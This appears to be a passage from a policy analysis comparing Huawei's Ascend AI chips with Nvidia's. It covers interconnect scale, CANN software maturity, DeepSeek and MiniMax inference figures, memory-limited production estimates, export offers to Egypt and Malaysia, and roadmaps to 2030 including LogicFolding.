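The much larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026, will connect 8,192 chips. If they are all 950DTs, it would do 4-bit arithmetic as fast as about 1,200 B300s, which would fill 17 Nvidia racks. It would have as much memory bandwidth as about 4,100 B300s, or 57 racks.

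Those totals assume that the chips can share work without waiting for each other. Huawei cannot give 8,192 chips the kind of network Nvidia has inside a rack, where every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. The SuperPoD therefore has a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight such groups. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but data for a distant chip crosses links shared with thousands of others. If many chips send data across the system at once, they will spend part of their time idle.

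Software can reduce this problem by assigning the work that exchanges the most data to chips that are close together. Google's largest systems connect 9,216 chips and also have speeds that depend on location, so the approach can work. Huawei has not published figures showing how fast data can cross the whole SuperPoD, so the loss is hard to estimate.

Running mixture-of-experts models is probably the work that best suits a large domain. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). Spreading the experts over more chips means each chip reads fewer parameters from memory. The chips must exchange messages constantly, but Huawei says 96 percent of those messages are two bytes long, so how many messages a chip can handle matters more than how much data its connections can carry. Results from Nvidia's products give some support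 to the idea that large domains help with these models. On the first day that DeepSeek V4 was available, Shan and colleagues got up to five times as much output from a GB200 rack as from B200s, which work in groups of eight.

DeepSeek warns in its documentation that spreading experts across more chips helps only until memory bandwidth stops being the bottleneck. After that, it only adds communication and waiting. DeepSeek's own Ascend service runs on domains of 128 chips, far fewer than 8,192. Bigger domains also use more power and have more parts that can fail. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's engineering could narrow the gap in practice, but sees too few results from production systems to assume that it makes up for the weaker chips.

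### CANN and CUDA

Nvidia's software platform is CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN, first released in 2018. This software determines how a model is divided between chips and what each chip does while it waits for data, and it can matter more than the hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another, both running on CUDA.

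CANN has improved a lot since early 2025. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA could run them properly on the first day. When V4 came out in April 2026, both CUDA and CANN could, but AMD's software could not. AMD's chips initially produced one or two tokens a second for each user, and AMD needed about a month to make them 100 times faster. The Ascend 950 also adds hardware support for the style of programming that CUDA uses, which should make it easier to adapt software written for Nvidia chips.

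Analysts disagree about how mature CANN is. Shan and Patel call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed", and they expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI says that CANN remains years behind CUDA. Both could be right for different customers. Huawei and DeepSeek worked together on V4, and DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its programming libraries on 30 September 2026. A company with an unusual model and no help from Huawei engineers would have a much harder time. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, a report in the state-run Global Times, acknowledges that most software for running large models was tuned for CUDA, which made adapting it to Ascend slow and unrewarding.

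DeepSeek narrowed this gap on 1 December 2026 by publishing DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve customers on Ascend chips. But *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that it withheld some of the system. The missing parts include the storage system that shares earlier results between machines and the software that balances work between copies of the model. Another company can learn from DeepInfer, but it would have to build those parts itself to get DeepSeek's results.

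### Training on Ascend

The best-known failure on Huawei's Ascend chips came in 2025, when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Huawei's Ascend chips can now handle smaller training jobs. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller version of V4, on 128 Ascend 910Cs. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with extra examples. The run completed 800 steps of 128 examples each, with no numerical errors or skipped steps. Each example was up to 8,192 tokens long, so the run used at most about 840 million tokens. Companies train new frontier models on trillions of tokens with tens of thousands of chips, and a fault that appears once a month on 128 chips would appear several times a day on 20,000. The experiment shows that a company can adapt an existing model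 on Ascend, but it is only weak evidence that anyone could train a frontier model from scratch on these chips.

### Running models on Ascend

Early results on inference (running a finished model) were better. DeepSeek researchers reportedly found in early 2025 that a 910C gave about 60 percent of an H100's performance. This figure is only a rough guide, because press reports gave no details of the model or the number of users. On paper, the 910C has 81 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed and 96 percent of its memory bandwidth, so the 60 percent result suggests that Huawei's software used its hardware considerably less efficiently than Nvidia's did.

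Huawei claims that its newer 950PR chip has 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20 at a quarter of the cost (Uko, 2026, *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*). The H20 is a weakened chip, so beating it gives little indication of how the 950PR compares with the B300. The H20 also has more than twice the 950PR's memory bandwidth, so the claim probably applies to prompt processing.

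SemiAnalysis tested its own 950PR in October 2026. Shan and Patel timed how long each small task took to read from memory as they added more tasks. The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 tasks and 182 with 56, but jumped to 391 with 64. This suggests that the chip can work on 56 such tasks at once while the rest wait for a second round. The timings also confirmed that the chip has two dies. Engineers need this kind of detail to write fast programs for the chip, but it doesn't show how quickly a 950PR would run a large model.

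The most useful evidence comes from DeepSeek's own service. When it released DeepInfer, DeepSeek published figures for V4.1 Flash, a later version of its smaller model, under heavy customer traffic on the 950DT. It set them beside figures for a competitor's chip that it did not name, as HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) reports:

| Measure, per chip | Ascend 950DT | Competitor | Competitor's lead |
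|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens processed per second | 26,030 | 77,740 | 3.0 times |
| Answer tokens written per second | 7,409 | 17,840 | 2.4 times |
| Typical wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 1.35 times |
| Revenue per hour at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 2.7 times |

Customers would notice little difference, because the Ascend system starts its reply less than a tenth of a second later. But DeepSeek needs 2.7 Ascends to earn as much as it does from one Nvidia chip. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in November that Huawei was about two years behind, half of Epoch AI's estimate. He may have been judging the chips by results like these rather than by their peak computing speed.

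The workload favoured a chip with weak arithmetic. The average request contained about 98,400 tokens, but the system could reuse stored results from earlier requests for 97.2 percent of them, leaving about 2,800 new tokens to process. Long documents sent for the first time would need far more arithmetic, and the total gap would be closer to the threefold gap that DeepSeek measured for prompts.

### The gap grows with the number of users

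DeepSeek also published charts for the 950DT and Nvidia's B200 running its model with identical settings. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a December 2026 analysis on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), gives values read off those charts. Both systems spread the model's experts over 64 chips and handled about 130,000 tokens per request. DeepSeek varied only the number of users each chip served at once. The last column below applies the burden formula, assuming that a B200 costs twice as much as a 950DT.

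| Users per chip | 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | 950DT as share of B200 | Largest burden for a governed B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | none |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | none |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | none |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 6% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 23% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 28% |

With eight users per chip, neither chip is fully used, so the B200's extra speed makes little difference. As users are added, the 950DT soon reaches its limit while the B200 still has spare capacity. The amount of data that the chips must move through memory, which TMTPost blames for the gap, can't be the whole explanation, because the 950DT has half of the B200's bandwidth but falls to 36 percent of its output. Serving many users also takes a lot of arithmetic, and TMTPost puts the 950DT's arithmetic speed at only 18 percent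 of the B200's.

The Ascend chip nearly ties its competitor at eight users, but it then produces only about a quarter of what it could with 256, so a company would need almost four times as many chips for the same total output. DeepSeek does not say how many users it puts on each chip, but TMTPost estimates about 64 from the speed customers get. The production figures fit that estimate reasonably well, since the 950DT generated answers at 42 percent of the competitor's rate, between the table's values for 64 and 128 users.

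In prompt processing, by contrast, the 950DT ran at about 37 percent of the B200's speed regardless of load. This is twice what its arithmetic capacity would suggest, probably because the B200 was not using all of its own capacity.

These charts may still understate Nvidia's lead. Shan and colleagues found that Nvidia's rack systems run DeepSeek's models much better than eight-chip B200 servers do. DeepSeek's Ascend system had 128 chips in one fast network domain, and if the B200s were in groups of eight, some of their traffic would have crossed a slower network. A buyer choosing between governed B300 racks and Ascends would probably see a wider gap than DeepSeek did.

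### MiniMax's comparison with the GB300

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that released its M4 model on 3 December 2026, made the most striking claim for Huawei. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. MiniMax reported that a 950DT could generate a total of 1,589 tokens a second while giving each user 100 tokens a second. *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4* (Downing, 2026) describes this as matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300, the system that contains the B300. *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (中国宁波网, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts M4's output at three times that of the Kimi K3.1 model on a GB300.

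The 950DT and the GB300 chip ran different models. The result would be remarkable if they had run the same one, because a 950DT has 13 percent of a GB300 chip's arithmetic speed and half its memory. But how many tokens a chip can generate depends on how much computation the model needs per token, and MiniMax designed M4 to need very little.

Models store intermediate results for the text so far and reread them for every new token. MiniMax's M4 needs about a quarter as much space per token for this store as the company's previous design, and it keeps the parts it seldom needs on solid-state drives. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that M4 also consults only about 0.2 percent of the data when it writes a token. In MiniMax's tests of token writing alone, the new design was eight times as fast as the old one. A model change that large could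 hide the whole difference between Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300.

A fair test would run M4 on both chips. M4 would probably run much faster on a GB300 than Kimi K3.1 does, because M4 reads less from memory, which helps any chip. MiniMax has also made M4 open, so buyers with Nvidia chips can use it too. Still, the result shows that a company with good engineers can serve a very large model on Ascends at a useful speed, which weakens the leverage Nvidia's lead gives over buyers with a fixed job to do. But MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, scored M4 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint on building it.

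### Other Chinese chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, but buyers have other domestic choices. T-Head, Alibaba's chip design arm, makes the Zhenwu M890, and MiniMax also runs M4 on large M890 systems. Iluvatar CoreX has reported that its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on selected benchmarks, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). This is weak evidence that the chip is better overall, because a company that picks its own benchmarks can usually find some that it wins.

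Cambricon is one of the more promising smaller designers and is increasing production, but it competes with Huawei for the same scarce Chinese memory. Some of the other designers' chips are far behind. Hygon's K100-AI does 192 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a fifth of an H100's speed, and has 64 GB of an older type of memory. A buyer outside China would also have to adapt its software to a platform with fewer users than CANN. Huawei is therefore the most relevant Chinese supplier for most buyers who refuse governed chips.

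### Where the lead is large and where it is thin

Nvidia's lead is largest in training new frontier models, which takes a great deal of arithmetic, constant communication between thousands of chips and software that keeps running for weeks. Huawei is weak in all three. A buyer training these models is close to the 71 percent ceiling for arithmetic, and the risk of a failed run raises that ceiling further. Chinese AI companies seem to agree, since they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

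The lead is moderate for companies that serve models to large numbers of people. If the competing chip in DeepSeek's table costs $40,000 and Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000, the competing chip earns about 1.35 times as much revenue per dollar spent on chips, and the largest burden a buyer would accept is about 26 percent. Adding $10,000 to each chip for buildings, power and networking raises this to 38 percent. The 950DT would have to cost less than about $14,800 to be better value on purchase price alone. These estimates are for DeepSeek, which has unusually good engineers and software written for its own model. A Malaysian cloud company that rents chips to customers running many different models would get less out of Huawei's CANN software, so it would probably accept a larger burden.

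Nvidia's lead is small for work that needs quick replies for a few users, and for fixed jobs on a model already adapted to Ascend. On price alone, a buyer with such work would have no reason to accept any burden on a governed B200, but it might still accept one if it could not get Ascends.

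## How many Ascend chips can reach buyers

Buyers can switch to Ascend chips only if Huawei has some to sell. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei cannot make enough for its Chinese customers and recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing scarce components. A shortage like this preserves leverage even where Nvidia's performance lead is small.

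A shortage usually lowers s in the formula 1 − s/r, where s is the share of its desired alternative chips that a buyer can get. A price rise raises r instead. If Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 for a 950DT predates the increase, the chip now costs $32,000, which raises r on memory bandwidth from 1 to 1.6 and the largest burden from zero to 38 percent. If Huawei had kept the old price and made customers queue, s would have fallen. Putting the full shortage into both s and r counts it twice.

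### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 production are 1.5 million Ascends from Huawei and 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. The average Ascend provides about 0.6 H100-equivalents and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9, so the totals are 0.88 million and 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent if Huawei's is at the top of its confidence interval and Nvidia's at the bottom.

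Memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish, so Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support. The last two columns are approximations based on the chips' specifications.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents, by TPP | H100-equivalents, by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese non-HBM memory | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 410,000 |
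| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |

Chips with foreign memory make up a third of the units but more than 40 percent of the computing power on either measure. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's total is between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's.

The 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI checked only that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produced enough of the cheaper memory to make that figure plausible. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but this only weakly confirms the total, because both reports may be based on the same plans.

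The estimate of 430,000 more 910Cs depends on how much foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei has stockpiled. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei, subtracts what Huawei has used since, and allows for one chip in five failing during packaging, the step that joins processors and memory. The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and memory smuggled in 2025 brings the total to 430,000. If Huawei got 70 percent instead, the remainder would be enough for only about 150,000 before adding the smuggled memory.

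Epoch AI estimated smuggling from the revenue of two Samsung memory distributors that analysts suspect of supplying China. It treated any unusual revenue as smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) judged that this route had already closed, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal.

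The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM could be too low. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will reach each year's forecast capacity only in December, and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer (the silicon disc that a factory cuts into dies) to finishing an Ascend. Together these assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They are sensible for a factory that is still expanding, but if CXMT expanded early in the year, Huawei could make many more 950DTs. On the other hand, the estimate assumes a 950DT with 96 GB of memory, and the same supply would be enough for only about 160,000 of the 144 GB version.

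Huawei's shortage is worst for the 950DT, the chip that competes best with Nvidia's. Huawei will make only about 320,000 of them in 2026, mostly late in the year.

### Why other estimates differ

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blablová and Rahman, from press reports | 200,000 (910B only) | 400,000 (Huawei's target) | none |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
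| McGuire, median case | none | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | none | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | none | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The lowest figures come from press reports that Blablová and Rahman (2025) collected in July 2025 for *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, also starts from public estimates. Its median case uses the top of their range for 2025, and its high case doubles that figure. Patel and colleagues instead tracked the dies and memory that Huawei had obtained, including those from abroad. Their central estimate for 2025 is therefore about the same as McGuire's deliberately high case.

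McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. In their September 2025 SemiAnalysis report, however, Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 for 2025, and said CXMT's memory could support 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. McGuire's figure probably comes from the 2026 estimate, applied to the wrong year.

For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall unless more foreign HBM arrived, while Epoch AI expects it to nearly double. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total. The chip uses slower memory, an option Patel and colleagues considered but thought unsuitable for leading models.

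The two estimates of Chinese HBM are close. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT in 2026, or roughly 32 million gigabytes. The 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would use 23 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets only three-quarters of CXMT's output.

These disagreements hardly change the comparison with Nvidia. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei's computing output in 2026 is only about 4 percent of Nvidia's, partly because McGuire also assumes that Nvidia will make more chips than Epoch AI expects.

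### Processor dies are no longer the main limit

Huawei's first problem was getting processor dies. It obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC through intermediaries, in violation of US export controls. Each 910C needs two, so these were enough for at most about 1.4 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026, which would leave SMIC as the main source.

Blablová and Rahman cite reports that less than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies (the yield) is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 square millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18 percent for dies of 665 square millimetres, like the 910C's, and about 35 percent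 for dies of 400 square millimetres, like the 950's. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would provide about three and a half times as many good dies for the 950 as for the 910C.

At a 35 percent yield, with a fifth of the chips lost in packaging, 1.07 million 950s would take roughly 4,400 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that SMIC would have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so the 950s would need about 7 percent of it. The 950 uses SMIC's newest process, which is only part of that capacity and may have a lower yield, but even at half the yield, the 950s would need only about 15 percent of the total.

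Dies also do not seem to have been the main limit on production in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips because it lacked the memory for the rest.

### High-bandwidth memory is the main limit

Most of Huawei's memory so far has come from South Korea. On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on HBM exports to China, with full compliance required by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between the announcement and that deadline, out of 11.4 million it supplied directly in total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026.

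Chinese officials seem to agree that memory is the bottleneck. According to Patel and colleagues, they asked Washington to relax the HBM controls in trade talks in 2025, but did not ask it to restore access to TSMC or to advanced chipmaking machines.

CXMT is the main domestic replacement for foreign HBM. It already makes ordinary memory in large volumes, but it has had to convert production lines to make HBM, which connects a stack of memory dies through tiny vertical holes. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Export controls have slowed this expansion but not stopped it, because CXMT can still buy the equipment for the vertical holes from Japanese suppliers. A smaller company, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and Epoch AI assumes that all of it goes to Huawei.

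Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers. More spending alone cannot close this gap within a year, because new memory lines take time to build and then more time to produce reliably. Huawei's supply in 2027 depends mostly on how quickly CXMT expands and how much foreign memory smugglers can deliver.

### Chinese customers want more than Huawei makes

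Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, though DeepSeek may take delivery over a longer period. Alibaba and ByteDance have bought the 950PR (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

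Nobody has published a good measure of total Chinese demand, but past sales give a rough idea. McGuire notes that China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the export controls. If Chinese companies wanted the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would need 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents, or five to six and a half times what Huawei will make. Other Chinese designers would add only about 0.2 million to the supply. Revenue is an imperfect guide to computing power, and demand may have changed a lot since the controls began, but Huawei would fall well short even if actual demand were half this estimate. So even if Ascends outsell Nvidia's chips in China, as Huawei claims in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), many Chinese customers could still go without.

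McGuire concludes that China is unlikely to send scarce chips to data centres abroad, which would put s close to zero for foreign buyers. The prediction is reasonable for large orders, but Huawei has been offering chips in small quantities.

### Offers outside China

According to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026), Huawei approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025 with a couple of thousand chips but completed no sales. It offered only its second-best model because it was making too few 910Cs. The Trump administration warned that year that using a 910C anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. Patel and colleagues wrote that Malaysia immediately distanced itself from the Ascend.

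Huawei had more to offer in 2026. In June the head of its Latin American cloud business told Patrick that the company was considering Ascends for its services there, but gave no timeline. In August it bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months, using 1,408 of its best 950-series chips for training and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running models. The State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that President Xi visited Cairo on 1 September and agreed with President Sisi to "expand cooperation" on AI. Later that month The Straits Times still described Egypt as a market Huawei was exploring.

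Malaysia may become a larger customer. Its government is considering 910Cs for a $494 million project meant to give the country more control over its data (Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). Choosing them would make it the first foreign government to openly pick Chinese AI chips over American ones (Stan, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, 2026). As of September, the government had not announced a decision, and the number of chips was unclear (Wang, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, 2026).

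Huawei could fill both orders without much effect on its Chinese customers. Egypt's 2,008 chips would be about 0.13 percent of Huawei's 2026 output and would match at most 300 B300s in 4-bit arithmetic. There is no reliable price for the 910C, but at an assumed $20,000 each, half of Malaysia's budget would buy about 12,000, or less than 1 percent of Huawei's output. For a government project that Beijing wants to win, s could be close to 1 despite the shortage. The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology, so commercial demand at home may not decide where the first few thousand chips go.

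Larger buyers would have more trouble getting enough Ascend chips. The United States planned to sell 35,000 GB300s to the United Arab Emirates in 2025, according to McGuire. Matching their 4-bit arithmetic speed would take about 236,000 Ascend 950s. Matching only their memory bandwidth would take 70,000 950DTs, more than a fifth of the 2026 supply. Huawei could not fill an order that size without making DeepSeek or another Chinese customer wait. A Gulf government or a large Malaysian cloud company therefore has a weak alternative to Western chips, even if it would be happy with the Ascend chips themselves.

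The buyers that Huawei can supply may also be the ones most reluctant to accept governance features. A government that wants control over its national data may need only a few thousand chips, and it will probably object to a chip whose location or operation a foreign authority can check. However, a buyer that gets its first order may not be able to get more of the same chips later. The 910C relies heavily on foreign memory that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up in 2026, so Malaysia, for example, might have to expand with newer chips that Chinese companies also want.

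A Huawei bid can help a buyer even if the company never delivers a chip. Egypt received a competing American offer after Huawei bid to supply about 2,000 chips. A government negotiating over governed chips could use a similar bid to ask for a lower price or fewer conditions.

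## How fast the gap may close by 2030

Huawei plans to launch its next AI chips sooner than forecasters assumed. On 17 September 2026 its rotating chairman, David Wang, said the company would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). Huawei had planned to launch both in the fourth quarter. The change roughly halves the gap that forecasters expected between the best Huawei and Nvidia chips in late 2027. It affects Huawei's total output much less, because that depends mostly on memory.

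### The two roadmaps

Huawei plans a new chip generation every year and expects each one to do arithmetic twice as fast as the last. The 970 is due in 2028, the 980 in 2029 and the 990 around 2030. Nvidia's next chips after Rubin are Rubin Ultra and Feynman, and Epoch AI expects both in 2028. The speeds below are peaks, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations per second.

| Period | Huawei's newest chip | Nvidia's newest chip | Nvidia's lead in arithmetic | Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth |
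|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 950DT: 2 | Rubin: 35 | 17.5 times | 5.5 times |
| 2027 | 960DT: 4 | Rubin: 35 | 8.75 times | 2.3 times |
| Most of 2028 | 960DT: 4 | Rubin Ultra: about 38 | 9.5 times | 3.2 times |
| End of 2028 | 970: 8 | Rubin Ultra: about 38 | 4.75 times | 2.2 times |
| 2029 | 980: 16 if it doubles again | Feynman: no figure | unknown | unknown |
| 2030 | 990: no figure | Feynman or its successor | unknown | unknown |

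The 960DT's speed figure comes from 李 (2026), *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*. The table's figure for its memory bandwidth, 9.6 TB/s, comes from Huawei's September 2025 roadmap and may no longer be right, because Huawei has since split the 960 into two products. Peddie notes that some of Huawei's announced numbers still lack a datasheet. Rubin Ultra's speed is also uncertain, and Epoch AI thinks it could be anywhere from no faster than Rubin to twice as fast.

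Nvidia's lead jumps when Nvidia releases a chip and drops when Huawei does, so a forecast for a given year can depend on the month. The row for the end of 2028 may understate Nvidia's lead, because Feynman could be shipping by then. Nvidia will reportedly build Feynman from two stacked layers of logic, with more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip, compared with 224 million for Rubin. If Feynman's speed rose in proportion to its transistor density, it would do about 80 quadrillion operations a second, ten times as many as Huawei's 970 and five times as many as its 980. This estimate is crude because a larger package would raise the figure and heat could lower it.

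Buyers also can't install a large system as soon as its chip launches. Huawei won't start selling the supernodes that link thousands of its 960 chips until the third and fourth quarters of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为全联接大会* (2026). For customers who want one, the 17.5-fold gap will last well into 2027.

### The 17-fold forecasts

Epoch AI forecast a gap of about 17.5 times for 2027 by dividing Rubin's speed by the 950's. In December 2025 McGuire forecast that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027, measured by total processing performance (TPP), up from about five times when he wrote. Both forecasts rest on the companies' published roadmaps, so they don't independently confirm each other. Huawei has since moved the 960DT forward, and reports suggest that Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra racks have slipped to 2028. If the 960DT arrives on time,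 the gap in late 2027 will probably be closer to nine times than 17.

Epoch AI's other forecast, that Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, holds up better. Epoch AI measures the lag by finding the Nvidia chip that an Ascend roughly matches and counting the years between them. The 970 should come close to the B200, which appeared in late 2024, about four years earlier. A 980 with 16 quadrillion operations a second would pass the B300 about four years after the B300's release. The 960DT will match the 8-bit speed of the H200, which reached customers in 2024, and should have about twice its memory bandwidth, so it will be about three years behind. Huawei moved this generation forward by nine months but did not bring forward the 970.

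### Making a faster chip without the best machines

Chip designers have four main ways to fit more computing power into a product. They can pack transistors more densely, make each die larger, put more dies in one package, or stack dies on top of each other. The gains multiply, so a company that can use all four increasingly outperforms one that can use two.

Transistor density depends mainly on lithography, the step that prints a circuit pattern onto silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Export controls keep those machines out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and gets finer lines by patterning the same layer several times, but every extra pass takes factory time and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI expects this approach to leave SMIC at about the 5-nanometre class for the rest of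 the decade. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise density by about 20 percent, to 137 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC plans two new generations by 2029, which would keep its chips about twice as dense as SMIC's.

Defects make larger dies a poor option for Huawei. At the defect rate that gives the 950's dies a yield of about 35 percent, only 12 percent of dies twice that size would work. Doubling the die size would therefore cut the working silicon per wafer by about two-thirds.

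Huawei's remaining option is to add more dies to each package. It wants the 970 to do four times as much arithmetic as the 950, and N+4 will provide only a factor of about 1.2. The other factor of 3.3 has to come from more silicon, faster clocks or better circuit design. If it all came from silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 square millimetres of logic, or nearly seven dies the size of the 950's. China is strong in packaging, but a package with seven dies and more memory stacks has more joints that can fail, and each failure wastes more good parts. Nvidia is also adding dies to its packages, and TSMC expects its largest packages to grow from 5.5 times the area of the biggest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

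### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to get around the density limit by stacking logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, explains the reasoning in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*. Much of the delay in a modern chip comes from signals travelling along wires, so designers can speed up the chip by shortening the wires, even if the transistors stay the same size. LogicFolding splits a circuit across two wafers and bonds them together, copper pad to copper pad, so a signal can pass to the other layer instead of crossing the chip.

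The pads have to be very close together for this to work. If they are far apart, designers can only move whole blocks of the chip to another layer. Designers can split individual circuits once the distance between pads is less than about three times the distance between wires in the chip's top layer. *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (ZeR0, 2026), a Chinese translation of He's revised paper, gives a distance of 1.5 micrometres between pads and about 0.72 between wires, a ratio of about 2.1.

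Huawei has used the technique in one product, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei claims a 55 percent increase in transistor density on the same manufacturing process. The paper by He gives the densities as 155 million transistors per square millimetre before folding and 238 million after. These numbers are not comparable with Epoch AI's figures for SMIC and TSMC. Epoch AI puts SMIC's densest process in mass production at 113 million, below He's 155 million for an unfolded chip, so she must be counting differently.

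Huawei also reports 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent faster clock, but customers can't have both at once. The power saving comes from running the folded processor core at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts, where it performs as well as the old core did at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. The faster clock, 3.1 GHz, requires full voltage. A chip's power rises roughly with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, so the folded core would use about 9 percent more power than the old one at that speed. 经济观察报's *华为更新韬定律论文，首次详细公开逻辑折叠工艺参数* (2026) reports that folding reduced the area by 37.5 percent. Each square millimetre would therefore give off about 75 percent more heat at top speed.

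Heat matters much more for an AI chip, which draws hundreds of watts, than for a phone processor, which draws about ten. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) argues that moving data uses most of a chip's energy, so shorter wires reduce the heat produced. Huawei's measurements support this for a phone chip running at equal performance. They are weaker evidence for a data-centre chip, because its buyers want the extra speed. Huawei's engineers also chose not to fold the circuits that use the most power, and an AI chip consists largely of such circuits.

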